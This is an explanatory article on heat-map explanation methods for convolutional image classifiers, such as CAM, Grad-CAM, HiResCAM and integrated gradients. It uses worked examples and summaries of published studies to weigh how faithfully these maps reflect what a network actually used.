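# Saliency and feature-activation heat-maps as explanations of convolutional network predictions, and how far they can be relied on

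## What a heat-map of a prediction claims to show

In image recognition, a heat-map is a coloured overlay on a photograph or scan that marks which parts of the picture mattered to a computer's answer. Warm colours usually mark important places, though in some maps red marks pixels that raised the score for an answer and blue marks pixels that lowered it. Researchers make these maps mostly for convolutional neural networks (CNNs), image models whose layers slide small learned filters over the picture and pass on the responses. A CNN can hold millions of numbers, hardly any of which mean anything alone, and a heat-map is the usual way to help people understand a single prediction. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of an online textbook, lists "sensitivity map", "saliency map", "pixel attribution map" and several more names for much the same kind of picture.

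### From pixels to a predicted class

A computer stores a 224-by-224-pixel photograph of a dog on grass as a grid of numbers, three per pixel (red, green and blue), each from 0 to 255.

The first layer of the CNN holds a set of filters, which are small blocks of weights. A filter commonly measures 3 pixels by 3 and covers all three colours, so it has 27 weights (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). The network lays the filter over one corner of the photograph, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, and records the sum of the products. It then moves the filter along by a pixel and repeats. The grid of sums is a feature map, and its values are large wherever the photograph resembles the pattern in the weights. The network learns that pattern during training, which adjusts the weights on labelled images until the answers are right. First-layer filters often end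 up looking like edge and blob detectors.

Next comes a simple step called a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces every negative response with zero. Pooling then shrinks the feature map. In the common version the network keeps only the largest value in each block of two by two, which turns 224 rows into 112. Later layers slide their own filters over the whole stack of feature maps from the layer before. As the grids get coarser the number of maps grows, and by the last convolutional layer a map may have only 14 cells by 14, each responding to a large patch of the photograph. (Grad-CAM, one of the best-known heat-map methods, colours the photograph from these coarse late maps.)

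The final layers combine the feature maps into one number per class, the class score. A network trained on the 1,000 categories of the standard ImageNet photo collection produces 1,000 scores. A final formula turns them into probabilities that add up to one, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. A heat-map normally concerns one score at a time, so the same photograph has one map for "dog" and another for "cat".

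Many heat-maps are based on the gradient of a class score. If an image has only two pixels, with brightness *a* and *b*, and a network's dog score is 2*a* + 0.5*b*, then raising *a* by 0.01 raises the score by 0.02, and raising *b* by 0.01 raises it by 0.005. The derivative is the change in the score divided by the change in the pixel, for a very small change, so it is 2 for the first pixel and 0.5 for the second. The gradient is the list of these derivatives, one for every input number. In this example it is the same for every image because the score is a weighted sum, but in a real CNN it differs from photograph to photograph. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that one forward pass and one backward pass through the network give the derivatives for all the pixels at once, so computing the gradient takes little compute. A gradient map colours each pixel by the size of its derivative.

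### Four questions that one picture can seem to answer

Suppose the map of the dog photograph glows over the dog's ear. A viewer will probably take this to mean that the ear was "important", but that word covers at least four different questions:

- Which pixels would change the score if someone nudged them?
- Which pixels contributed to the score?
- Which pixels are enough for the prediction, with everything else hidden?
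- Which pixels could the prediction not do without?

Strictly, the gradient measures only how the network's output would change if the input were changed slightly. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a car in a picture. Derivatives show what change would make the picture more or less car-like, but not what in the picture indicates that a car is there.

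An input can contribute most to a prediction even when a small change to another input would affect the prediction more. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a model that predicts someone's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. An extra dollar adds more in the second investment, whose derivative is 10. But if the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the predicted $115,000 and the second for $10,000. Both rankings are correct because sensitivity and contribution are different quantities. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out that sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input, while contribution is measured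 in units of output.

A pixel can also have a gradient of zero even though the prediction depends on it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its single input grows and then stays flat. On the flat stretch the gradient is zero because a small change in the input doesn't change the output, yet the input is the only reason the output is 1. The same happens in networks whenever the input already contains enough evidence that slightly more would not change the output.

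The same flattening pulls all four questions apart in a slightly larger example. Divide the dog photograph into three patches and let a number stand for what each one shows: ear = 1, muzzle = 1, grass = 0.1. The toy network computes

score = min(1, ear + muzzle) + 0.2 × grass

and answers "dog" if the score is above 0.5. (The cap is nothing exotic, since a single ReLU can produce it.) The score here is 1.02. Masking a patch means replacing it with a fill, in this case zero.

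| | Ear | Muzzle | Grass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in score per unit of nudge | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Contribution to the score | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Enough for "dog" by itself? | yes | yes | no |
| "Dog" lost if this patch alone is masked? | no | no | no |

Suppose a network predicts "dog" from an image containing an ear and a muzzle, either of which would be enough alone. A gradient map of this prediction would colour only the grass. It would correctly show where small pixel changes affect the score, but it would be a very poor explanation of why the network predicted "dog". A contribution map would colour the ear and the muzzle equally. No single patch is necessary, since the prediction changes only when someone masks both the ear and the muzzle.

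The contributions in the table also depend on a choice. If we mask the patches one at a time and record how far the score drops, the ear appears to contribute nothing, because the muzzle alone still brings the score to its cap. The 0.5 comes from requiring that the contributions add up to the whole score and that the ear and the muzzle, which play the same part in the formula, get the same amount. Both rules are reasonable, but a map with one colour per pixel cannot show that either patch would be enough without the other. Ancona and colleagues proved a version of this: none of the five methods they compared can correctly give the effect of removing every possible set of inputs, unless the network behaves like a weighted sum.

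Such redundancy occurs in real photographs as well as toy examples. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) shows a photograph of a goldfinch in which several different small regions are each sufficient for a confident prediction, and proposes showing people the set of alternatives instead of a single map. In *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues point out that a pixel can have a large gradient even when the same information is elsewhere in the image. They also found that different networks often need different parts of the same photograph, so whether a region is sufficient depends on both the network and the image.

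A region can be enough to produce a prediction when the rest of the image is masked, but stop being enough when a little more of the image is restored, which is not how people expect evidence to work. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) gives the example of a photograph that a standard CNN classifies as a ladybug. A small set of its pixels yields "ladybug" with all the others masked. Restoring at most 20 more pixels from the photograph changes the prediction to "eft", a young newt, and restoring the whole photograph changes it back to "ladybug".

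### Faithful and plausible are different things

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the network actually used, and plausible to the extent that it looks right to a person. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which concerns language models but supplies the definitions much of the field uses, warns against confusing the two and suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Readers can judge plausibility by looking at the map, but faithfulness is much harder to judge because nobody can check the map against an independent record of what the network used. Researchers rely on stand-in measurements, each with its own assumptions, and the results can vary with the task and the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

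A heat-map that highlights the dog in a photo does not prove that the network used the dog to make its prediction. Viewers hope to see the dog highlighted, and Ancona and colleagues warn that people who judge maps by eye will favour those that match their expectations over others that may better reflect the network's behaviour. If a network recognises dogs by the lawn they tend to stand on, a faithful map will highlight the lawn and look wrong to viewers.

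A heat-map can also highlight an animal that had no influence on the prediction. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) fixed some of a network's weights at zero, so that nothing in the bottom 24% of the image could affect any score, and trained the rest on ImageNet. The network still classified reasonably well, with the right class among its top five answers 87.0% of the time, compared with 90.4% without the zeroed weights. They then tested it on pictures with one animal in the part it could use and another of the same kind in the bottom 24%. Grad-CAM and six related methods all highlighted the bottom part. An eighth, HiResCAM, did not, but it also left blank a large area that the network did use. Ordinary networks have no such unused area, so the experiment doesn't measure how often their maps mislead, but it shows that a bright area on a map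 is not proof that the network used that area.

A map can also look right because it follows whatever stands out in the photograph. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained CNNs to tell cats from dogs under three conditions: with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, with the watermark on half of each, and with no watermark. Networks from the first condition learned to use the watermark, and did clearly worse once it was no longer associated with dogs. Maps from five common methods barely reflected this. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the maps gave to that area, while whether the watermark had been a clue to the class during training explained at most 3%. The maps looked rather like the output of a simple edge detector, which uses no information about the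 network.

In a similar experiment in Birchfield's textbook, the heat-map did reveal the shortcut. A network learned to recognise automobiles by a small white square in the corner of the training pictures. On test pictures with the square, the brightest point of its Grad-CAM map always fell inside the square. For a network trained without the square, it never did. This is a small classroom demonstration, and its measure is more forgiving, since a map can peak elsewhere and still strongly highlight a watermark the network doesn't use. The methods also differ, as Clark and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM. The safest reading is probably that some maps expose some shortcuts, and that a bright patch needs to be checked against the map of a network known not to use that patch.

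Even a map that marks the right location doesn't show what the network did there. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows a photograph of a dog with two maps, one of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and one of the evidence for "transverse flute". The two maps look essentially the same. A viewer who saw only the husky map would find it convincing, and authors tend to print only the map for the correct class.

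### The complaint, and a proposed remedy

Many people who work on explanations for ordinary users have a simpler objection, that heat-maps are hard to read. Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *SketchXplain*, call them "often unintuitive and semantically unclear". A user may learn where to look without knowing why that place matters. *CE-FAM* (2025) likewise objects that the maps only highlight regions and leave the interpretation to the viewer.

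One proposed remedy is to replace the colours with a critical region, a small part of the image on which the network still makes the same prediction when everything else is masked. This explanation addresses a specific one of the four questions, and anyone with access to the network can check it by running the masked image. But the ear and the muzzle were each enough, which leaves open which one the user should see. It is also unclear how much the region depends on the fill that hides the rest, whether a search can guarantee that the region contains nothing superfluous, and whether people understand a cut-out fragment better than a coloured overlay. Kelly and Chockler, who compute such regions, say explicitly that they do not claim theirs are easier to interpret.

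## Maps made from feature activations

A feature-activation map is a heat-map made from a convolutional network's feature maps, which are grids of numbers that keep the spatial layout of the photograph. These feature maps very often come from the last convolutional layer, which in many networks is the last layer to keep that layout. Methods for making the heat-map differ mainly in which feature maps they use and how much weight they give each one.

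### What one filter's map shows

The simplest approach is to enlarge a single feature map and lay it over the photograph. If the filter responds to pointed ears, the heat-map is bright at the ears. This shows where the filter responded, but not whether the network used that response to compute the score for "dog". Later layers might give the filter a large positive weight for "cat", a small one for "dog" and a negative one for "goldfish", and the heat-map would be the same for all three. A heat-map of raw activations leaves out these later layers, which, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out, matter to the prediction as much as the earlier ones.

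A CNN also produces too many feature maps to inspect individually. ResNet-34, a common mid-sized CNN, ends in 512 of them, and nothing in the network labels one as the ear detector. A useful heat-map must therefore combine the feature maps, weighting each by how the class score depends on it.

### Class activation mapping

One kind of network already contains those weights. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) used CNNs that average each feature map over all its positions (global average pooling). The network then computes each class score as a weighted sum of these averages, with one weight per feature map and class.

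Suppose the last layer has two filters and a grid of two cells by two. The ear filter gives [[4, 0], [0, 0]] (top row first) and the grass filter gives [[0, 0], [2, 2]]. Both average 1. If the weights for "dog" are 3 for ears and −1 for grass, the dog score is 3 − 1 = 2. The same sum works in the other order. Multiply each grid by its weight, add the grids, and the result is [[12, 0], [−2, −2]], which also averages 2. This combined grid is the class activation map, or CAM. In general,

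score = Σₖ wₖ × (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j) = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ [ Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j) ]

where Aₖ is the k-th feature map, wₖ is its weight for the class and Z is the number of cells. The bracket on the right is the map's value at cell (i, j). The derivation involves no approximation, because the cells are terms of a sum that the network computes anyway. (Networks often add a constant to each score as well, which Zhou and colleagues fixed at zero.) Every class has its own weights and so its own map. For one photograph of a domed building, the "dome" map highlights the round upper part and the "palace" map the flat lower part.

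Many networks of the time ended in several fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. Zhou and colleagues had to remove these layers and retrain the networks, which usually lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points.

Their evidence for the maps came from testing how well the maps located objects. They drew a box around the largest bright area and compared it with a box drawn by people. With five guesses allowed, their best network failed to give both the right label and a good box for 43.0% of images, although it was trained without boxes. A finer grid seemed to help. The original GoogLeNet, with a 7 by 7 grid, failed on 49.3% of images. The best network was a modified GoogLeNet with a 14 by 14 grid, and it had the lower failure rate even though it was slightly worse at naming the object.

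### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need for a special architecture by using gradients in place of the weights. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the class score at the cells of the feature maps, not at the pixels. It averages this gradient over each grid, uses the average as the weight of that grid, adds the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero:

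αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂score/∂Aₖ(i, j)

map(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j) )

Grad-CAM takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, and needs no retraining. In the kind of network Zhou and colleagues used, the gradient is wₖ/Z in every cell, so Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM, with two differences. Grad-CAM clips negative values, and its values differ by a constant factor, which disappears when the map is rescaled for display.

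In other networks the weight is an approximation, which Selvaraju and colleagues describe as a partial linearization of the later layers. The gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a pattern, and the activation measures how strongly the pattern is present. Their product equals the pattern's contribution to the score only if the later layers behave like a weighted sum.

Selvaraju and colleagues used the ReLU because they wanted only the evidence in favour of a class. They found that without it, the maps sometimes spread onto objects of other classes and located the right object less well. But the ReLU makes evidence against the class look the same as no evidence. In the example above, the two grass cells at −2 would get the same colour as the empty cell at the top right. To show such cells, Selvaraju and colleagues propose reversing the sign of the gradient, which highlights regions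 whose removal should make the network more confident.

The result is still a coarse grid. For the VGG network in the Grad-CAM paper, it has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell corresponds to a block of 16 by 16 pixels in a 224 by 224 photograph. Bilinear interpolation then fills the full image by blending the values of neighbouring cells, which produces the smooth contours of a typical Grad-CAM picture but adds no detail finer than the grid. The evidence behind a bright cell may also lie outside its block, since the cell responds to a larger patch of the image. Earlier layers have finer grids, but their maps separate the classes less well. Guided Grad-CAM, from the same paper, multiplies the enlarged map by a sharper gradient map of the pixels, so its fine detail comes from a different method.

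Software also commonly rescales each map so that its highest value gets the full colour, which means that a map's brightness doesn't show how strong the evidence was. For example, Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that the network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer" a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. They count this as robustness, which is fair if the map is used to locate the dog. But a viewer who saw only the boxer map couldn't tell that the network had given "boxer" almost no probability.

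The Grad-CAM paper tested faithfulness by comparing Grad-CAM's maps with maps made by masking one patch of the image at a time and recording the change in the network's score. Over 2,510 images, the average rank correlation with the masking maps was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for a popular gradient map. Grad-CAM's correlation was the highest of the three, but it was still weak.

### Other ways to set the weights

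Most successors keep the weighted sum and change the weights. According to Pham (2023), *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability*, Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average of the gradients with a weighted one. This mainly helps with photographs that contain several objects of the same class, because an object that fills only a few cells of the grid, such as a small second dog, counts for little in a plain average.

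Gradients have the flattening problem from the earlier examples, and Pham adds that the feature map with the highest gradient weight may not be the one that raises the network's confidence most. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM avoid gradients by changing the network's input or its feature maps and measuring the effect on the class score. Score-CAM enlarges a feature map to the size of the photograph, rescales it to run from 0 to 1, and multiplies the photograph by it, so that only the places where the filter responded stay visible. It then runs the network on the masked photograph and weights the filter by how much the class score changes, compared with the changes for the other filters. Ablation-CAM deletes one feature map inside the network and uses the fraction of the class score that is lost as that map's weight. If the dog score falls from 10 to 7, the weight is 0.3.

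Both methods need a separate run for every feature map, which means 512 runs for a ResNet-34, and Pham lists Score-CAM as needing too much computation. The gain looks modest. On a composite measure that rewards compact, consistent maps whose highlighted parts preserve the prediction, Pham reports 78.6 out of 100 for Score-CAM, 76.4 for Grad-CAM and 76.3 for Grad-CAM++. Ablation-CAM also shares a weakness with masking the ear and the muzzle one at a time. If two filters detect ears and either is enough for the prediction, deleting one changes little, so both can get a weight near zero.

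All of these methods need a class score, but some networks don't produce one. A face or bird recogniser may instead turn each image into a list of numbers (an embedding) and pick the class whose reference images have the most similar embeddings. This lets it handle classes that were absent from its training. Liao, Gao and Zhang (2023) devised a method for such networks in *Feature Activation Map*. The capitalised name refers only to this method, not to the whole family. It weights each feature map by its share of the similarity between two images. If pooling two feature maps gives 3 and 1 for the test image and 2 and 1 for the reference image, the products are 6 and 1, so the first map contributes six sevenths of the cosine similarity and the second contributes one seventh. The method then rescales the shares so that the largest becomes 1 and the smallest 0, and adds the weighted maps as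 before.

Here the rescaling removes the second filter from the map, even though that filter supplied a seventh of the similarity. This matters less with hundreds of filters. But no weight can be negative, so a filter that made the two images less alike can't darken the map where it responded.

Liao and colleagues tested the method on five networks that recognise birds from a single reference photograph. When they masked the test image with its own map, the similarity to the reference fell by 8% to 15% on average, but in 40% to 45% of cases the similarity rose. Between 36% and 45% of the map's brightness lay inside a box around the bird. These figures are hard to judge because they compared the networks with one another and reported no results for a map from another method or a blank map.

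### One weight for a whole grid

CAM, Grad-CAM and the variants above give each feature map a single weight. This is harmless if the later layers treat all positions alike, as average pooling does. But in a network without such pooling, the same activation can raise the score in one corner and lower it in another.

Suppose a single feature map is [[2, 0], [0, 2]] and its gradient is [[3, 0], [0, −1]]. The gradient averages (3 + 0 + 0 − 1)/4 = 0.5, so Grad-CAM multiplies the whole feature map by 0.5.

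| Cell | Response | Gradient | Grad-CAM | Response × gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top left | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 |

Grad-CAM marks the two corners equally, even though the response at the bottom right lowers the score. The last column shows the map from HiResCAM, which *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) proposed to fix this problem. HiResCAM multiplies the gradient and the feature map cell by cell, without Grad-CAM's averaging step, and then adds up the filters.

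To see how much this matters on photographs, Draelos and Carin built versions of two standard networks without average pooling, so that Grad-CAM and HiResCAM could produce different maps. Grad-CAM's maps differed from the networks' actual calculations for all 20 object classes. The researchers showed 250 pairs of maps to 42 online workers, who generally found the Grad-CAM map bigger, rounder and more focused on the object. For dogs, the workers judged the Grad-CAM highlight bigger in 71% of answers and the HiResCAM highlight bigger in 14%. Grad-CAM also overlapped the objects' outlines slightly better with one network (31.8% against 29.1%), and the two methods were nearly level with the other.

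So the less faithful map looked better, and on one network it also scored better on localisation. Draelos and Carin conclude that nobody should judge whether an explanation is correct by its overlap with an object, since a correct map scores badly whenever the network relies on the background. They also show chest scans in which Grad-CAM highlights the heart and the body wall for findings in the lungs, while HiResCAM highlights the lungs. These examples are hand-picked, but they show how a doctor could think the network had made a mistake when it hadn't.

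### Brightness where the network cannot look

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau tested this fault on a realistic network in the experiment with the blocked bottom strip, reported in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)* (IJCAI 2025). They zeroed the weights leading out of the lower 9 of the 14 rows in the last feature maps of a VGG-type network. Cells in the upper rows still draw on pixels some way below them, so only the bottom 54 of the photograph's 224 pixel rows can have no effect on the prediction.

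The first set of test pictures consists of pairs of ImageNet photographs, one above the other, and an image generator produced the second. The score is the square root of the sum of the map's squared values in the strip, as a percentage of the same quantity for the whole map, and lower is better. Grad-CAM scored 22.7 on the joined photographs and 21.6 on the generated pictures. Score-CAM did a little better (19.9 and 18.5) and Grad-CAM++ a little worse (28.8 and 28.5). EigenCAM, which extracts the dominant pattern across the feature maps, scored 51.7 and 55.8.

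A score of 22.7 means that about 5% of the map's squared brightness lies in the strip, so the scores are not percentages of the map's area or brightness. A map with the same value everywhere would score 49. Grad-CAM therefore put clearly less in the strip than a uniform map would, though the correct amount was zero. The scores also varied a lot between pictures, with a standard deviation of 13.4 for Grad-CAM on the joined photographs.

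HiResCAM's score of exactly 0.0 was almost inevitable, because it multiplies the activations by the gradient cell by cell, and the gradient is zero in any cell whose outgoing weights are zero. For the same reason, it wrongly left a large area blank, covering all 9 lower rows of the grid rather than just the 54 pixel rows.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a theorem about a much simpler network, with one convolutional layer of V filters, max pooling and one fully connected layer. All its weights are random, except that those from the lower half of the pooled grid are zero. If V is above 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at any position is at least

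(V − 20)/√V × √(h′w′/16π) × τ²/(hw) × ‖m‖

where h × w is the size of the grid before pooling and h′ × w′ its size afterwards, τ is the spread of the random weights, and ‖m‖ is the overall brightness of the patch of image under that position. The bound is positive wherever the patch isn't completely black, and it is the same in the half the network uses and the half it ignores.

The theorem is probably a weaker warning about trained networks than it sounds, because it relies on random weights. These are as often negative as positive, so the sum at each position averages zero before the ReLU. The ReLU sets negative sums to zero, which makes the average positive. Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that their main limitation is the focus on untrained networks, though they cite work in which networks stay close to their starting weights during training. But even in a trained network, Grad-CAM's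 formula doesn't force the map to zero where the later weights are zero, and the experiment with the trained VGG confirms this.

### The same blob on every wafer

In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (May 2026), Jia, Zhao and Li report a stranger failure in a factory inspection task. They trained networks on maps of silicon wafers, which mark each chip as working or defective. The networks had to sort the defect patterns into nine classes, such as a ring, a scratch or a cluster in the centre. A ResNet-18 with added attention modules (which reweight its feature maps) and a DenseNet-121 both reached a balanced accuracy of 90%.

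The ResNet's Grad-CAM maps were almost unrelated to the wafer. In a panel with one wafer from each class, all nine maps showed nearly the same blob in the upper left corner. Most of the apparent difference between classes in the overlays came from the wafer showing through. The DenseNet's blobs were in other corners and didn't follow the defects either. Over 594 test cases per network, the rank correlation between map and defects was 0.04 for the ResNet and 0.02 for the DenseNet.

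A network might use something other than the defects, so Jia and colleagues also tested the maps against the predictions. They set pixels to zero, starting with the brightest on the map, and plotted the probability of the predicted class. The area under this curve is small if the map ranks the decisive pixels first. For the ResNet, it was 0.486 with Grad-CAM's order and 0.498 with a random order. For the DenseNet, Grad-CAM did slightly worse than random, at 0.544 against 0.508. RISE, which hides random parts of the image thousands of times, did find decisive pixels, with areas of 0.091 for the ResNet and 0.130 for the DenseNet.

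A check for obvious coding errors found none. Grad-CAM passes a well-known test in which researchers randomise the network's weights, so passing it evidently doesn't guarantee a useful map.

But this result does not show that Grad-CAM fails on ResNets in general. When the test used a blur instead of zeros, the ResNet's Grad-CAM map moved from third to first among the study's four pairings of network and method. On a second dataset, of colour photographs of objects such as carpets and transistors, Grad-CAM clearly beat RISE on the zero-fill test with the same kinds of CNN (0.413 against 0.886 for the ResNet, 0.671 against 0.938 for the DenseNet), though that comparison rests on one training run per network.

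### Where the maps are exact

Draelos and Carin proved that HiResCAM is exact for a CNN that ends in one fully connected layer, provided the map comes from the last convolutional layer. Such a network computes the class score by multiplying each filter's response at each cell by a weight, summing the products and adding a constant. The gradient of the score with respect to each response is therefore that response's weight. So the HiResCAM value of a cell is that cell's part of the sum, and the values add up to the score minus the constant.

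If the network also averages each feature map before the final layer, the weight is the same at every position, so averaging the gradient loses nothing, and CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map. Standard ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets, which are among the most widely used CNNs, have this design. For networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG, Draelos and Carin offer no guarantee for Grad-CAM or HiResCAM, and they knew of no gradient-based method that had one for every architecture.

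The wafer networks belong to these favourable families. If they kept the standard final layers, averaging the gradients can't have caused the failure. The size of the grid is a likelier cause. A standard ResNet-18 shrinks an image 32-fold in each dimension, so a wafer map of 64 by 64 pixels would leave a grid of only 2 by 2, which fits the blobs' position in quadrants. Each of those four cells can draw on most of the wafer, so even an accurate measure of its contribution to the score may reveal almost nothing about where the defects are. Grad-CAM did better on the colour photographs, which were 256 pixels wide and would give an 8 by 8 grid, but those networks had also trained on ImageNet first, which may matter more. Jia and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to how indirectly Grad-CAM reflects the network's decision, with the coarseness of the map as a second factor.

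The exactness also applies only to the class score, while the network's answer depends on how the scores for different classes compare. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* shows that this makes the displayed map partly arbitrary. Suppose the dog map has two cells, 3 and −1. After clipping and rescaling, they appear as 1 and 0. Now add 2 to every cell of the map for every class. All the class scores rise by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same for every image. But the dog cells are now 5 and 1, which appear as 1 and 0.2, so an area that was blank is now faintly coloured. Rescaling from the lowest value to the highest prevents this, but then the lowest cell always looks blank, whatever it contributed. A cell that adds the same amount to every class score can also be bright on every map without affecting the answer.

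Kim and colleagues struggled to say in words what a displayed CAM value means. Their best attempt was the feature value before pooling and conversion to a probability, relative to the highest such value in the image. They doubted that even experts would find this easy to communicate. Their alternative, CALM, changes the network so that each cell holds the joint probability that the decisive cue was there and that the image belongs to the class. The cells add up to the predicted probability of that class. CALM requires training the network in this new form, and it lowers classification accuracy.

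## Maps made from gradients at the pixels

A gradient map gives every pixel its own value, so it is finer than a Grad-CAM map. But the plain version usually looks like a scatter of bright dots. Most later methods in this family try to reduce that scatter, and several of them also change what the map measures.

### The plain map

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the plain map to a CNN trained on ImageNet. If a class score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel mattered. A CNN's score isn't a weighted sum, but very close to a given photograph I₀ a weighted sum approximates it:

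score(I) ≈ w · I + b, with w = ∂score/∂I at I₀

A colour photograph has three derivatives per pixel, and Simonyan and colleagues dropped the signs and kept the largest of the three.

The map measures only sensitivity. Simonyan and colleagues expected the bright pixels to lie on the object, and they roughly do. In a 2013 ImageNet contest for locating objects, their method had an error rate of 46.4% with five guesses allowed, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had learned from labelled object locations. Their result also depended on a separate segmentation step, which first spread the bright spots to similarly coloured neighbours.

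Without the signs of the derivatives, the map can't separate evidence for a class from evidence against it, but the signs are a poor guide to that anyway. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out that brightening a ball's pixels makes it stand out more if it is white on a dark background, and less if it is dark on a light one. The derivatives have opposite signs, though both pictures show a ball equally well.

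The map also depends on whether the gradient is that of the class score or of the probability. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, hiding the dog lowers the dog score and so raises the probability of "cat". A map for the probability of "cat" therefore highlights the dog's pixels, as Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) point out in *XRAI*.

### Why it looks noisy

Smilkov and colleagues think the dots probably appear because the derivatives fluctuate sharply with meaninglessly small changes in the image, although the network may really depend on those scattered pixels. They took one photograph and gradually added noise too faint for people to see. The network classified every version correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed substantially.

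In a network with ReLUs, a pixel can have a large gradient even if it hardly affects the score. Each ReLU is either on or off for a given image. While none of them switches, the score is a linear function of the pixels and its gradient is constant, but when one switches, the gradient jumps. As a pixel brightens, for example, the score might repeatedly rise with a slope of 5 for 0.01 units and then fall with a slope of −5 for the next 0.01. The pixel would then hardly matter, because the score would never move by more than 0.05, but its derivative would always be large.

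Smilkov and colleagues call their explanation a conjecture. The maps can also be hard to display, because a few pixels typically have far larger gradients than the rest. Unless the software caps these values (at the 99th percentile, for example), the map may be almost entirely black.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

Averaging away the noise would not help with a score that has gone flat. The function that rises to 1 and then stays flat, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan use in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, is a network with one input and one ReLU:

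f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

At x = 2 the ReLU receives −1 and outputs 0, so the output is 1 and the gradient 0, although f(0) = 0.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, looks at the gradient along the whole way from a reference image, the baseline, to the photograph. With a black baseline, the images along the way are the same photograph at increasing brightness. The method averages each pixel's gradient over these images and multiplies the average by the difference between the pixel and its baseline value:

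IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here x is the photograph, x′ the baseline, F the network's output and α the fraction of the way from x′ to x. For the small network, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying that average by the distance of 2 gives x an attribution of 1.

That the attribution equals the change in output is no accident. Integrated gradients has a property called completeness:

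Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

The attributions add up all the small changes in the output along the path, so they must sum to the total change. This provides a check on the calculation, because a computer can only average the gradients over a finite number of steps. With five steps, at x = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the attribution is 0.8. This is 0.2 less than the total change, so five steps are too few. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the error within 5%.

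Integrated gradients therefore measures how much each part of the image contributes to the prediction. In the earlier example with the ear, the muzzle and the grass, it gives exactly the contributions in the table.

But completeness fixes only the total credit, and later work has proved limits on what complete methods can reveal. For example, a network might output the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0 for both. The first input is always the smaller along the straight path, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit, even though the output would also fall to 0 if the second input were 0. A cost-sharing rule from economics, which changes one input at a time and averages over the possible orders, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. They favour the straight path because, they argue,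 it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike.

Kapishnikov and colleagues found a similar fault in integrated gradients by testing it on random functions of two pixels. Each function had the value 1 when both pixels were at 127 and fell below 0.5 when either moved away, so both pixels were equally critical at the peak. For some functions, the method gave one pixel zero credit. The attribution depended on how the function behaved far from the peak, along the path from black.

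### Compared with what?

The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero wherever the photograph matches the baseline, so with a black baseline, a black pixel gets no credit, however the network used it. Kapishnikov and colleagues show a photograph of a black beetle for which integrated gradients leaves the middle of the beetle blank and highlights bright background pixels. They fix this by combining a run from a black baseline with one from a white baseline. A pixel of brightness 0.2 is 0.2 from black and 0.8 from white, and these distances add up to 1 for every pixel.

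The attribution also depends on the baseline. In the one-ReLU network, x = 2 gets an attribution of 1 from a baseline of 0, 0.5 from a baseline of 0.5, and 0 from a baseline of 1. All three are correct, because each equals the change in output between its baseline and x = 2.

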